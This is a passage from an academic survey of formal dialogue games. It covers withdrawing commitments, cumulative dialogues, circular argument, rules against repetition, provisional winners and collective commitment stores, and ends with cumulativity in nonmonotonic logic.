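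This result comes closer to a settled claim than anything else in these systems. Olga must stand by the conclusion as long as she stands by the premises that Peter used. The rule does not prevent her from withdrawing a premise, however, so the conclusion is only as firm as the premise she can most easily give up. If she granted the frost premise freely, she can withdraw it just by saying so. If it was a presumption, she has to produce evidence against it. If all three premises were axioms or principles, she cannot avoid the conclusion without leaving the dialogue.

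The guarantee also does not cover the truth of the conclusion, and it does not apply to anyone who has not accepted the premises. If a skater arrives later and has heard that a thaw is coming, Olga's loss in a game about the canal gives him no reason to treat it as safe. At most, he can accept that if the three premises are true, the canal is safe.

In Lorenzen's games, a conclusion follows from the other side's concessions if the player defending it can win against every possible reply. A single win shows only that he won against the replies he actually got, so it may not establish even the conditional claim. In the example this makes no difference, because Olga never had a real choice. In a longer dialogue with many choices, she might lose because she chose badly, and then she would have to concede something that does not follow from her premises. She could get rid of it only by withdrawing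 a premise that may be true.

### Who may revoke a commitment

A speaker cannot always withdraw a commitment to act without the other person's agreement, although everyone discussed so far has assumed that speakers withdraw their own commitments. Krabbe begins his paper with someone who has promised to be home at six because guests are coming to dinner, but later calls to say it will be ten. The partner will want a serious reason, and may not accept it.

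In *Retraction and revocation in agent deliberation dialogs*, the computer scientists McBurney and Parsons describe a protocol for software agents that are deciding what to do. Like Krabbe, they want to allow retraction within limits, so their protocol specifies who may revoke each commitment.

If Ann promises Ben that she will book a hall, she must book it unless Ben releases her. If she commands Ben to book it, only she can cancel the command. If she entreats him to book it and he agrees, he can cancel it. If she proposes to book it herself, either of them can cancel. These powers apply from when the other party accepts until someone carries out the action. McBurney and Parsons present this as one consistent reading of the four words and expect the rules to differ between cultures and even between stages of the same dialogue. Ann may also be able to take back her entreaty after Ben has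 agreed, with some loss of reputation.

In the formal protocol, a single kind of move covers all four cases. It specifies an action, the condition for carrying it out, the agent who is to act, and the set of agents who can legally revoke the proposal. The proposer chooses this set during the dialogue, so the designer does not have to fix it in advance. Each agent's public record is divided according to who may revoke each entry. The protocol therefore cannot record a commitment that nobody can revoke, because an entry with an empty set would not belong to any part of the record.

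Krabbe expects retraction rules to be fairly permissive in deliberation and strict in an inquiry, where people want to build up knowledge. This seems too simple, because a promise made during deliberation can bind the speaker more tightly than anything she asserts in an argument about the weather. She cannot withdraw the promise even if she retracts everything else.

McBurney and Parsons apply their rules only to statements about action. If the same rules covered claims, a speaker who had conceded a premise could withdraw it only with her opponent's permission, and the opponent could safely build a case on it. But the reason for letting Ben release Ann is that he knows whether he still needs the hall, and so can judge when the promise has served its purpose. This reason does not carry over to claims, since an opponent who is winning because of a false premise is a poor judge of whether to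 let the speaker correct it.

### What an honest mistake costs

Suppose Olga accepted the almanac in good faith and then notices that the copy on the table is last year's. If she accepted it as a free concession in a lenient dialogue, she can withdraw it. If it was a presumption, she has to give a reason, and the wrong edition is a good one. If it was a principle, she cannot correct the mistake without closing the dialogue. If she notices during an embedded strict dialogue, she has to lose that dialogue before she can withdraw the premise, which is awkward but still lets her correct the mistake. If the whole dialogue had been strict, it would have ended with Olga conceding a conclusion drawn from the wrong almanac.

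A presumption is the only type in the table for which the rules depend on the speaker's evidence. The other rules treat an honest correction and a tactical retreat alike because the speaker makes the same move in both cases, and it would be hard to tell them apart without knowing her motives. The rules therefore penalise speakers for admitting mistakes rather than for making them. A speaker who knows that r is false and keeps defending it loses nothing until her opponent exposes her, while one who withdraws r at once loses q and s as well.

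There is some justification for making withdrawal burdensome, since it gives speakers a reason to check a premise before they grant it and lets opponents build on it. The stability adjustments are much easier to defend than a fixed penalty would be. An honest speaker who has given up r would not want to keep using q, and Olga would not want to accept premises that imply something she denies. The rules mostly just require them to finish a change they have already begun. The heavier burdens are that a speaker may be unable to correct a principle at all, and that she loses the dispute if she withdraws her thesis.

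Some of the difficulty comes from the logic of the permissive system, which, like Mackenzie's, has no room for exceptions. Prakken tries to reconstruct the dispute about Paul's car under these rules and finds that Olga can either accept "if a car has an airbag, it is safe" and lose, or challenge it and make Paul argue for it. If she conceded the rule with ordinary cars in mind, she has to withdraw it entirely, even though she was not really mistaken about it.

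How much a penalty for retraction discourages honesty also depends on the purpose of the dialogue. Walton and Krabbe wrote these rules for two people who are trying to convince each other. When Peter gives up a bad thesis, he loses, but the discussion has succeeded, and he can take some satisfaction in that. *Commitment, Types of Dialogue & Fallacies* contrasts this with a debate, in which each participant tries to persuade an audience or a referee. A debater gains nothing from a good outcome that goes against him. If he notices a mistake that his opponent and the referee have missed, any rule that penalises him for correcting it gives him one more reason to keep quiet. AI debate puts its debaters in this position, so a penalty that works reasonably well between Peter and Olga could do more harm there.

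## Cumulative dialogues, and the restating of withdrawn claims

Hamblin's Obligation Game has no move for withdrawing a statement, and Walton and Krabbe's strict dialogues forbid withdrawals until they close. In dialogues of this kind, a statement that a speaker has accepted stays accepted at every later point, and dialogue theorists call them cumulative. (Logicians also call some kinds of inference cumulative, meaning that adding a conclusion already drawn to the premises changes no other conclusion. That is a different property.)

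In a non-cumulative dialogue, a speaker can give up a claim and later accept it again. It is not obvious how much weight the second acceptance should carry, especially if the speaker's reason for it depends on the claim he gave up. Woods and Walton defined cumulativeness while trying to answer this question about a speaker called White, who doubted that the shop's lights were on and then accepted again that they were, because the shop was open.

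### The definition and its model case

The definition has four ingredients: a set W of points, an ordering < of these points, a language L of statements, and a function f that gives each statement the value 1 or 0 at each point. The points can be moves in a game or stages of someone's knowledge, so the definition applies to dialogues and to logics. As printed, it counts a system as cumulative if and only if, for every statement A and all points wᵢ and wⱼ,

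if wᵢ < wⱼ, then f(wᵢ, A) = f(wⱼ, A).

Woods and Walton model a cumulative system with the tree that the logician Saul Kripke used to interpret intuitionistic logic, in which a statement counts as true only once someone has established it. Each node of the tree is a possible state of the evidence. The table gives their example, in which A can again stand for "the shop is open", B for "its lights are on" and C for "it sells batteries".

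| Node | Established there | Nodes that come directly after it |
|---|---|---|
| G | A | H1, H2 |
| H1 | A, C | none |
| H2 | A, B | H3, H4 |
| H3 | A, B | none |
| H4 | A, B, C | none |

Someone at G knows only that the shop is open. She may stay there indefinitely, or she may learn about the batteries (H1) or the lights (H2). The same two statements hold at H2 and H3, but at H2 she may still find out that the shop sells batteries. At H3 she can rule this out, so "not C" holds there.

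Kripke stipulates that a simple statement that holds at one node also holds at every node reachable from it. It follows that compound statements also continue to hold. For example, "if A then B" holds at a node when, at every node reachable from it, either A does not hold or B does. Any node reachable from a later node is also reachable from the earlier one, so a conditional that holds at the earlier node also holds at the later one.

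To apply the definition to Hamblin's game, Woods and Walton treat the lines of a dialogue as the points and consider one player at a time. The value of A at a line is 1 if A is in that player's store and 0 otherwise. White has B in his store at the start and loses it at his third move, so Hamblin's system is not cumulative. Cumulativeness is a property of the rules. Two players might finish a game without withdrawing anything, but neither could have relied on this beforehand. Since the test applies to one player at a time, a protocol could be cumulative for one debater but not for the other.

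### Why only acceptance should be permanent

The printed definition has a flaw, because it keeps both values fixed. B has the value 0 at G and 1 at H2, so Kripke's tree fails the definition that it was supposed to illustrate. Woods and Walton's proof that the tree is cumulative considers only the value 1. It shows that a statement stays established once someone has established it, and this supports only a one-way condition:

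if wᵢ < wⱼ and f(wᵢ, A) = 1, then f(wⱼ, A) = 1.

Under the printed version, players could neither gain nor lose commitments, so everyone would finish with the commitment store they started with. If Olga doubted at first that the skating weather was holding, she could never come to accept it. Even the Obligation Game would fail the test, since the respondent's concessions accumulate. Under the one-way version, a speaker who grants a claim cannot withdraw it, but one who refuses a claim may still grant it later.

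A designer might also want refutations to last, so that a debater who has lost a point cannot raise it again. Making the value 0 permanent is a poor way to do this, because 0 covers both claims a player has rejected and claims nobody has mentioned. On Kripke's tree, a refutation is itself a statement, "not C", which the one-way condition already preserves. A debate could copy this by making the loser of a point accept its negation.

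But a player in Hamblin's game can have both C and "not C" in his commitment store, whereas on the tree C can never hold after "not C" does. If the rules forbade withdrawal, a player who had accepted both would have no legal answer to a resolution demand. The designer would have to either keep contradictions out of the store, which Hamblin thought impractical, or let a player lose the game by contradicting himself.

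Claims also last for different reasons in the two systems. A statement on the tree lasts because someone had enough evidence to establish it, and the model assumes that later evidence will never undermine this. In a cumulative dialogue, a statement lasts because a rule requires it to, even if the speaker accepted it on no evidence. Such a rule can close a question for the rest of the debate, but it does not make the answer safe to reuse.

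### Is it a circle or a change of mind?

An argument begs the question if it relies on the claim it is supposed to prove. Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, discusses a stock example in which a bank manager asks Smith for a credit reference. Smith says that his friend Jones will vouch for him. The manager asks how he can know that Jones is trustworthy, and Smith assures him that Jones is. This assurance could persuade the manager only if he already trusted Smith.

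Black's argument has much the same structure. He first supports A with B and later supports B with A, but White withdraws B in between. Woods and Walton first analyse the exchange on a Kripke tree, where an argument is not circular if its conclusion becomes established later than its premises. Black's first argument is not circular, because B is established at the start and A only afterwards. By his second argument, both are already established, so neither can be a new conclusion, and on this analysis Black begs the question.

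Woods and Walton then raise what they call a "formidable objection" to their own analysis. The tree is cumulative, so B is still established in it when Black gives his second argument, although White has just withdrawn B. Applying the same test to White's actual store gives the opposite result. He holds A but not B before Black's answer, and holds both after it, so the conclusion is new. White had the right to withdraw B and to accept it again. One could accuse him of vacillating, but on this view nobody has committed a fallacy.

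They also consider whether the circle depends on why White accepts each claim. They try defining A as grounded on B if one player states A right after the other has stated B and "if B then A". White's acceptance of A is then grounded on B, and his later acceptance of B is grounded on A, which makes the dialogue circular. But they are not satisfied with this definition, because they do not know what to say about A once White has withdrawn B. Whether he should also give up A depends on whether he remembers why he accepted it, and whether he had another reason all along or has found one since. The transcript does not show these things. A system like Girle's DL3, which records the reason a player gave for a claim, would help only a little, since White may have accepted the claim for a different reason.

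They suggest a parallel definition for trees, on which Q is grounded on P if P holds at one node and Q holds at the next. They do not mention that P itself still holds at the next node, so every established statement that has a next node would be grounded on itself. The obvious repair is to require that Q be new at the later node. If the nodes form a single line, two statements can then never be grounded on each other, because each becomes established only once and one of them must come first. Withdrawal causes so much trouble because it lets a statement be established more than once. B enters White's store twice, and he may have different grounds for it each time.

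Woods and Walton think that cumulative systems give a clear and simple account of circular argument, and that extending that account to systems with retraction obscures the idea. They leave open whether a workable account exists for systems with retraction.

### Mackenzie's answer

Mackenzie replied in 1979 with DC, in which players can withdraw claims but a challenge stays on record. Wells and Reed (2012) report in *A domain specific language for describing diverse systems of dialogue* that Woods and Walton responded to DC and Mackenzie answered them again. His approach does not require anyone to know why White accepts a claim. Yuan and colleagues quote his description of question-begging as asking the other side to grant a premise that "contains the substance of what is under dispute". In DC, a claim is under dispute if the other player has challenged it.

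Suppose White begins by accepting neither A nor B, and asks why A. Black answers with B, and White lets this pass, so both players now hold B and "if B then A". White later asks why B, which removes B from his store. Black cannot reply with A, because White's challenge to A is still on record. White may change his mind about B, but Black may not then use A to defend B after using B to defend A.

The original rule also blocks some good arguments, as Woods and Walton objected in 1982. Mackenzie's amended rule allows a challenged statement if it follows in one step from what the challenger accepts, so Black may use A to support C as long as White holds B. Once White challenges B, A no longer follows from what he accepts, and Black cannot use A to defend B. But suppose White has also accepted that a customer just walked out with a full bag, and that if so, the shop is open. Then A still follows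 from what he accepts, and Black may use it even to defend B.

This comes close to the notion of grounding that Woods and Walton could not define. The rule works because it depends on what White accepts now rather than on why he accepted something earlier. But it is a rough substitute, since it covers only support that is one step away.

The original dispute seems to have confused White's right to change his mind with the quality of Black's argument. White can be within his rights even if Black gives him no reason to believe anything. Walton holds that an argument succeeds only if the listener can accept its premises independently of the conclusion he doubts. By this standard, Black's second argument fails if the lights were White's only reason for thinking the shop was open, and may succeed if he has another reason. Walton makes a similar point about people who vouch for one another in a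 circle while an outsider vouches for one of them. The referrals are circular but do not seem to beg the question.

White's final store records none of this. It contains A, B and a conditional in each direction, so each claim appears to have support. If nothing outside the pair supports either claim, someone who reuses them has no evidence for them. The fact that B survived a withdrawal and a second argument is not evidence that it has withstood testing.

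### A logic with two kinds of concession

Krabbe studied withdrawal through logic in *Noncumulative dialectical models and formal dialectics* (1985), an earlier version of which is part of his dissertation, *Studies in Dialogical Logic* (1982). He works in Lorenzen's tradition, but here the opponent may accept a sentence at one stage and dispute it later. One section of the earlier version deals with the "withdrawal of contingent concessions", so not every concession can be withdrawn.

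Krabbe proves that his dialogue systems are equivalent to systems of natural deduction for parts of S4, a logic of necessity. In S4, a plain statement may hold at one point and fail at a later one, but "necessarily A" holds at a point only if A holds at every point reachable from it. A speaker could therefore grant A for the time being, or grant that A is necessary and so commit herself for good. To prove that something is necessary in such a system, one opens a sub-argument and may bring into it only statements marked as necessary, which excludes anything granted only for the time being.

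S4 combines cumulative and non-cumulative commitments and distinguishes them by the content of the statement. Olga might grant that the ice holds today and also that ice of a certain thickness necessarily carries a skater. If the discussion turns to next week, Peter can still use the second statement but not the first. In Krabbe's later classification of commitments, fixed and mutable concessions can have the same content, and whether the speaker may withdraw a concession depends on how she came to make it.

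The equivalence does not carry over easily to ordinary debates. The systems keep the roles of proponent and opponent strictly separate, and a reviewer of the 1985 paper doubted that the results apply to systems like Hamblin's, where both players can make and withdraw claims. The equivalence also does not determine whether an opponent had a good reason for withdrawing a concession, since it concerns which arguments are valid when concessions may lapse.

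### Inquiry as the cumulative type of dialogue

Walton regards inquiry as the type of dialogue that is meant to be cumulative. People conducting an inquiry build later results on earlier ones, so they should accept a claim only when the evidence is strong enough that they will not have to retract it. *Reconsidering RepStat Rules in Dialectical Games* (Wells and Snaith, 2022) reproduces Walton and Krabbe's classification, in which inquiry and persuasion dialogue both aim at stable agreement, but an inquiry starts from an open problem and a persuasion dialogue from a conflict.

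This makes sense as an aim, but real inquiries often fall short of it. Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, which Mackenzie cites in his reply to Woods and Walton, reconstructs how mathematicians repeatedly revised a theorem about polyhedra and its proof as counterexamples turned up. Walton himself allows that people may need to retract claims to knowledge during discovery. If the rules forbade this, participants who found a mistake could only start again or carry it into everything they built on it. It seems better to treat cumulativeness as a standard for deciding when to accept a result. Banning withdrawal doesn't improve the evidence, though it may make people more careful about what they accept.

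In *Cumulativeness in Dialectical Games*, first presented at a conference in 2006, Wells (2013) examines how cumulative various formal games are and proposes using this property to decide which games suit which situations. The idea is attractive because an inquiry and a casual argument about the weather need different rules. But a simple division into cumulative and non-cumulative games would be too coarse, because it groups games in which players can withdraw claims without penalty with games in which doing so can lose them the game.

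Walton's game CB+ is not cumulative, since it allows withdrawal, but it has a rule against what Walton calls ambivalence, which is accepting a statement and then retracting it once it looks like a liability. As Wells and Reed describe the rule, a player who denies being committed to something that follows from his other commitments risks losing the points he has scored so far, and perhaps the dialogue. Under this rule, White, who withdrew B while still holding A and "if A then B", would have put his whole score at risk. A player with few points has little to lose by the same move, so the penalty discourages withdrawal least when the player is already behind.

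### Rules against repetition

Retraction also makes it harder to guarantee that a dialogue will end. Designers of dialogues between software agents usually want this guarantee. The standard solution, which Wells and Snaith trace back to Hamblin, is to forbid an agent either from stating anything already in its own commitment store or from making the same move twice. An agent with no legal moves left, or with nothing to say that it has not already conceded, must then concede the dispute.

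These two bans treat withdrawn claims differently. Suppose a game has twenty possible statements. If nobody can withdraw anything, the ban based on the store lets each player make at most twenty statements, and similar limits on questions and challenges ensure the game ends. But if players can withdraw claims, a player can state B, withdraw it, and state it again, because B is no longer in his store. He can repeat this forever without breaking the ban, so the ban guarantees an end only if the dialogue is also cumulative.

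A ban on making the same move twice guarantees that the dialogue ends, but it can stop players from responding to new evidence. White used his one withdrawal of B at his third move, so once he accepts B again at his fourth, he can never withdraw it, even if he walks up to the shop and sees that the light was a reflection. Similarly, a player who has stated a claim and then withdrawn it can never restate it, whatever new evidence he finds. Each claim stays where it stood when the player ran out of moves, which may have little to do with the evidence.

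A less drastic rule would let a player restate a withdrawn claim, or withdraw a restated one, only by giving a reason nobody has given before. If the number of possible reasons is finite, the dialogue would still have to end. The rule would need a way to recognise an old reason in new words, which is easy with a fixed list of statements but much harder in ordinary language.

A ban on repetition also prevents useful restatements. Wells and Snaith point out that in Walton and Krabbe's permissive system, a participant may become committed to a conclusion long after the other side first stated it. In an ordinary conversation, the other side would restate the conclusion to make sure that the participant accepts it. This would also help in Hamblin's game, where Black accepted that the shop was open by remarking that it looked like rain. Confirmation matters most in a cumulative dialogue, because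 a speaker who accepts a claim through a misunderstanding cannot withdraw it later.

Wells and Snaith take examples from a collection of simulated consultations between real health professionals and an actor playing a patient. In one, an interviewer finishes by restating the steps the patient has said she could take to maintain her weight. The summary makes no new argument, but it lets both of them check that they have agreed to the same plan. In another, the patient feels overwhelmed by the advice, and the professionals go back over some of it in smaller pieces. A strict ban on repetition would have prevented this, because they were already committed to the advice. These few examples, chosen to illustrate the point, show that repetition has legitimate uses, but not how often people need it or how much a ban would harm a consultation.

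People also repeat themselves to put pressure on someone. In a 1997 television interview, Jeremy Paxman asked the British politician Michael Howard "Did you threaten to overrule him?" at least twelve times. Wells and Snaith think the repetition made the lack of an answer more obvious than a complaint would have. But repeating a question adds no evidence about what happened, and it could also wear down a respondent who had already given an honest answer that the questioner disliked.

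Any list of the circumstances in which repetition is acceptable is fragile, according to Wells and Snaith, because a conversation will eventually produce a case that nobody anticipated. They propose running a permissive game and a strict one at the same time. Both sets of moves are available throughout, and a move in either game can affect the other, whereas Walton and Krabbe's embedded dialogue suspends the permissive discussion. Software agents would mostly use the strict moves, which keep their options manageable, and people could use either set.

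Wells and Snaith have not tested the proposal, and they leave the details of interleaving the two sets of rules to future work. The whole conversation is no longer guaranteed to end, because a person can always return to the permissive game and repeat a claim. Limiting the number of repetitions would restore the guarantee. The designers would also have to specify what a repetition does to the commitment stores. Restating a claim that is still in the speaker's store need not change anything, but if she restates one she has withdrawn, the system has to determine whether she is only summarising what she used to think or committing herself to it again.

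## Provisional outcomes and their reuse as premises

In pure persuasion, nobody wins until one side gives in. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) describes a family of games in which anyone can work out who is winning after each move. The lead may change many times, so anyone who wants to use the result as a premise needs to know when it has stopped changing and what it depends on.

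### Who is winning so far

Every move after the first replies to one earlier move by the other player, and either attacks it or surrenders to it. A player can attack a claim by asking why, or surrender by conceding it. A player who is asked why can attack the question by giving an argument, or surrender by retracting the claim. A player can attack an argument by challenging a premise or by giving a counterargument strong enough to defeat it, or surrender by conceding a premise or the conclusion. Neither player can attack a surrender, so a surrender ends that line of the dispute.

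Prakken then gives each move a status. A move is "in" if the other player has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is out, so a move without replies is in. Otherwise it is "out", because at least one attack on it is in. The proponent is winning when his opening move is in, and the opponent is winning when it is out.

| Move | Reply | Paul's claim | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paul: My car is safe. | none | in | Paul |
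| 2. Olga: Why? | attacks 1 | out | Olga |
| 3. Paul: Because it has an airbag. | attacks 2 | in | Paul |
| 4. Olga: It does have an airbag. | concedes a premise of 3 | in | Paul |
| 5. Olga: All right, it is safe. | surrenders to 1 | in | Paul |

The lead changes at moves 2 and 3. Move 3 has no replies when Paul makes it, so it is in and Olga's "why" is out. That "why" was the only attack on move 1, so Paul's claim is in again. Move 4 changes nothing. Read literally, the rule would protect Paul's whole argument as soon as Olga conceded the airbag, so Prakken refines it to let her concede one premise and still challenge another.

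Olga was already losing before move 5, but she loses only when that move ends the dialogue. She has surrendered to the claim itself, so the claim stays in, whatever happens next, and she has no attack left that could put her ahead. A dialogue in this framework ends when the player whose turn it is has no legal move.

Suppose that, instead of making move 5, Olga takes the lead by citing the newspaper reports against move 3, and Paul regains it by calling newspapers unreliable on technical matters. Olga could now defend the newspapers, but the rules also let her return to move 3 and try another reply. She objects that the car's top speed is very high, which puts her ahead again.

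Paul could also go back and answer Olga's original "why" with a new reason, such as good brakes. He would then lead until Olga attacked that reason. Her point about speed counts just as much against the brakes, but an attack affects only the move it replies to, so she would have to repeat the point. If Paul retracts his claim instead, he surrenders to her "why" and cannot recover.

One of Prakken's stricter protocols requires every move to be relevant, which means that a player may attack an earlier move only if making that move "out" would give the attacker the lead. The turn passes to the other player as soon as the lead does. These rules keep the dialogue focused but leave some moves untested. Once Olga has mentioned the speed, she cannot answer Paul's remark about newspapers unless he regains the lead, so the remark stays "in". Someone who took "in" to mean "established" would conclude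 that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters, but the remark went unanswered only because Olga had a better use for her turn.

Prakken also connects the winner to a logic, using a standard rule from the computer scientist Dung to determine which of the arguments made so far are justified. The rule starts with the arguments that nothing defeats, adds any argument whose attackers are all defeated by arguments already included, and repeats until nothing changes. Before Olga mentions the speed, nothing defeats Paul's remark about newspapers, and this remark defends the airbag argument, so both are justified. Once she mentions it, the speed argument defeats the airbag argument and nothing defeats the speed argument, so the airbag argument is no longer justified.

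For several classes of games, Prakken proves that who wins matches what the logic implies about the arguments exchanged. This is a useful check on the rules, but it covers only arguments the players have made, and players need not believe their own premises. An opponent can also avoid losing by challenging every premise of every argument. Prakken mentions two remedies for this "filibustering". The game can fix some knowledge that nobody may dispute, or a third party can shift the burden of proof so that the challenger has to argue against the premise.

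### Recording what a group has established

Two people can finish a dialogue without agreeing on something that their combined knowledge supports. Prakken finds this problem in a protocol developed by researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool. Suppose Wilma has good evidence that a shop's lights are on and that the shop is open if they are, while Bob just believes it is closed. Wilma says it is open, and Bob says it is closed. She may not repeat her claim, so she can only ask why. Bob can cite only his belief that it is closed, and the ban on repetition then ends the dialogue before Wilma can mention the lights.

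Some systems therefore keep a separate record for the group. McBurney and Parsons (2000), in *Risk Agoras*, propose one for scientific debates, in particular about whether a chemical causes cancer. Each participant has a commitment store that labels each claim by how strongly she holds it. Another store belongs to "Nature" and represents the scientific community's current view. McBurney and Parsons base Nature's labels on the arguments that participants have provided, and update the store after every legal move. The community could instead vote on each label, or use the lowest or highest label that any of the claim's supporters gives it.

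| Nature's label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Open | Nobody has given an argument for the claim |
| Supported | Somebody has given an argument for it |
| Plausible | Somebody has given a consistent argument for it |
| Probable | As for "plausible", and nobody has argued for the opposite claim |
| Confirmed | As for "probable", and nobody has argued against a premise |
| Certain | The claim is a logical truth |

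In one hypothetical example, a participant asserts that a certain chemical causes cancer in humans. When asked for her argument, she cites experiments in which it caused cancer in rats, and the claim goes from open to confirmed. A second participant replies that the human body produces the chemical naturally and that such chemicals do not cause cancer. Both the claim and its negation are now labelled plausible. A third participant points out that rats also produce the chemical naturally, yet it gives them cancer. This undermines the second participant's argument, but both labels stay the same.

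This seems wrong. Under Prakken's rule, the counterargument would be out and the original claim back in. Nature's label depends on whether anybody has made a counterargument, not on whether the counterargument has survived. Read strictly, the rule also gives retraction no effect on the group's record. If the second participant withdrew his claim, he would delete it from his own store, but he would still have provided an argument for it. (A participant who does not want to withdraw a challenged argument may qualify it, for example by adding the premise that people receive doses similar to those given to the rats.)

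McBurney and Parsons hold that every scientific claim remains open to challenge, even a "confirmed" one. They call a consistent argument that nobody has countered a "provisional proof". They prove that the confirmed claims are exactly those with a provisional proof, provided that participants eventually put forward every available argument. In the example, the claim was confirmed after a single argument because nobody had countered it yet.

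Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025), in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, rely more heavily on silence as a sign of agreement. Their game is for experts, human or artificial, who need to agree on a recommendation. When a participant explicitly agrees with a statement, it goes into her own store and a collective agreement store. If somebody then asks for the statement to be explained, justified or clarified, the system removes it from the collective store. A retraction removes it from both the collective store and the speaker's own. Once everybody consents to end the discussion, the system adds all non-conflicting statements in the individual stores to the collective store. The designers assume that participants are assertive and cooperative, and so would have challenged anything they did not accept.

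In one example, a psychologist presents a 48-year-old woman who is tired, constipated and gaining weight. He diagnoses depression and recommends walking and a healthy diet. An endocrinologist argues that she has an underactive thyroid, and persuades the others. They agree on several blood tests, but the endocrinologist then asks why they should measure one particular hormone. This question alone removes that test from the collective store, and the test is not restored. When the discussion ends, the system adds both the thyroid diagnosis and the advice to walk and eat healthily.

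The psychologist gave that advice along with a diagnosis that the group later rejected. Nobody discussed the advice, and it counts as agreed because nobody objected. The advice is harmless here, but if he had also recommended an antidepressant, the same rule could have counted that as agreed too, unless the system recognised a conflict. Even the stability adjustments in Walton and Krabbe's system, which make one retraction force others, would not have removed the recommendation, because they do not remove a conclusion that has lost its support.

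Silence is also weaker evidence of agreement than the designers assume. Shaheen and colleagues reviewed fourteen publications on communication between medical experts and found a need for more equal participation in six of them, which they connect with power dynamics in medical organisations. A junior doctor who says nothing may disagree with a senior colleague or may not have been listening. The collective store is the system's output, and another program can use it to justify the recommendation to a patient, but it does not distinguish statements that people explicitly accepted from those added at the end.

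### Adding a conclusion to the premises

A group that has properly drawn a conclusion from what it knows would find it convenient to add the conclusion to its premises and reason from there. Mathematicians do this with theorems, and no later premise can invalidate a valid proof. In everyday reasoning, however, additional premises can remove conclusions. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic. In a standard example from Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, someone who learns that Tweety is a bird concludes that it flies, and gives this up on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

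It may still be safe to add a conclusion that one has already drawn. Write A |∼ b for "b is a reasonable conclusion from the premises A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* gives two conditions:

- Cut: if A |∼ a and A ∪ {a} |∼ b, then A |∼ b.
- Cautious monotony: if A |∼ a and A |∼ b, then A ∪ {a} |∼ b.

*Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021), which studies reasoning from past cases, calls inference cumulative if adding a conclusion to the premises it was drawn from yields no new conclusions (cut) and removes none (cautious monotony).

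Lecture slides from the University of Freiburg's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2004) illustrate cautious monotony with a party. If Mary goes, Clive and John normally go too. If Mary and Jack both go, John might stay at home, because Jack's presence is new information. But if Mary and Clive go, John should still normally go, because Clive was already expected. Cumulative inference therefore lets a reasoner withdraw the conclusion that Tweety flies after learning something unexpected, whereas a cumulative dialogue would not let a speaker retract her claim that it flies.

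According to Kraus and colleagues, Gabbay was probably the first to ask what a nonmonotonic system must satisfy to count as a logic. His three conditions were cut, cautious monotony and the requirement that premises follow from themselves. Some well-known systems do not meet all three. Kraus and colleagues credit Makinson with showing that cautious monotony can fail in Reiter's default logic, whose rules allow a conclusion as long as nothing contradicts it.

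Makinson's example needs only two default rules: p holds by default, and if "p or q" is given, not-p holds by default. Let p be "Ann has the key" and q be "Ben has the key". Ann normally has the key, which gives the first rule. The second rule sounds odd, but someone who says only that Ann or Ben has the key usually does not mean Ann, since otherwise they would have named her.

With no facts given, the second rule cannot apply at first, because nothing supports "Ann or Ben has the key". The first rule applies and yields "Ann has the key", which implies "Ann or Ben has the key". The condition of the second rule now holds, but the rule still cannot apply, because its conclusion would contradict "Ann has the key". The result is a single extension, which is a set of conclusions reached by applying the rules as far as possible without contradiction.

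Now we add "Ann or Ben has the key" as a bare fact and start again. If the first rule applies first, the result is the same as before. But if the second rule applies first, it yields "Ann does not have the key", which blocks the first rule and means that Ben must have the key. There are now two extensions, and Ann has the key in only one of them. A sceptical reasoner, who accepts only what holds in every extension, can no longer conclude that Ann has it.

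Nobody has learned anything new about the key. The sceptical reasoner still accepts that Ann or Ben has it, but no longer accepts that Ann does, which is how she reached that result. In the first run, "Ann or Ben" depended on "Ann" and could not be used against it. Once it became a premise in its own right, it also supported the rival conclusion that Ann does not have the key. A result separated from its grounds can thus undermine them. Recording the result as "Ann or Ben has the key, because Ann normally does" would have prevented the mistake, provided that the reasoner took the reason into account.

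### Should a logic have to be cumulative?

*Axiomatic Aspects of Default Inference* calls cautious monotony arguably one of the most fundamental assumptions for a nonmonotonic knowledge base to work. If a knowledge base supports two beliefs, its users should be able to add those beliefs to it. Otherwise they would have to keep deriving everything from the original premises or accept that storing one answer may change others.

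The same paper shows that sceptical default reasoning can violate the condition but satisfies it when extensions are unique. Makinson's example had only one extension at first, so uniqueness has to hold after the addition as well. *Cumulative default logic* (1992) instead modifies Reiter's system to restore cumulativity. One way to do this is to store each conclusion with the assumptions behind it. "Ann or Ben has the key" would then be stored with the assumption that Ann has it, and nobody could combine it with the conclusion that she does not.

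Some systems of argumentation are cumulative without such changes. *Relevance in Structured Argumentation* (2018) proves this for a class of systems that build arguments from possibly conflicting premises. The proof covers Prakken's rule for deciding which arguments to accept and two other common rules. Suppose the premises are "the shop is open", "it sells batteries" and "it does not sell batteries". The largest consistent selections each contain the first premise and one of the other two. Under Prakken's rule, the conclusions in these systems are those that follow from the premises common to all such selections, here "the shop is open". Adding one of these conclusions as a premise leaves the conclusions unchanged, because every selection already implies it. In the key example, by contrast, adding the conclusion created a new extension.

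The question needs restating for abstract argumentation, which considers only which arguments attack which. *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* (2019) points out that any argument such a system accepts is already in the system, so adding it again does nothing, and the usual definition of cautious monotony is not useful. The problem does not arise in assumption-based argumentation, where a conclusion is a statement that one can add to the premises.

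There is also a case against requiring cumulativity at all. A group that turns a tentative conclusion into a fact has changed its information, since it now treats the conclusion as more certain. Suppose a rumour suggests the bridge is closed, and nobody has heard otherwise. The bus is normally late when the bridge is closed, but an app shows it running on time. The app is more reliable than the rumour, but less reliable than the rule that a closed bridge makes the bus late.

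Prakken says Pollock's system compares arguments by their weakest step. In such a system, the argument that the bus is late is only as strong as the rumour that the bridge is closed, so the app's report that the bus is on time defeats it. The group concludes that the bridge is closed and that the bus is on time. If it then records the closure as a fact, the argument for a late bus becomes as strong as the rule that a closure delays the bus, and it defeats the app's report. Cautious monotony fails here, and it probably should, because a confirmed closure is a good reason to doubt the app.

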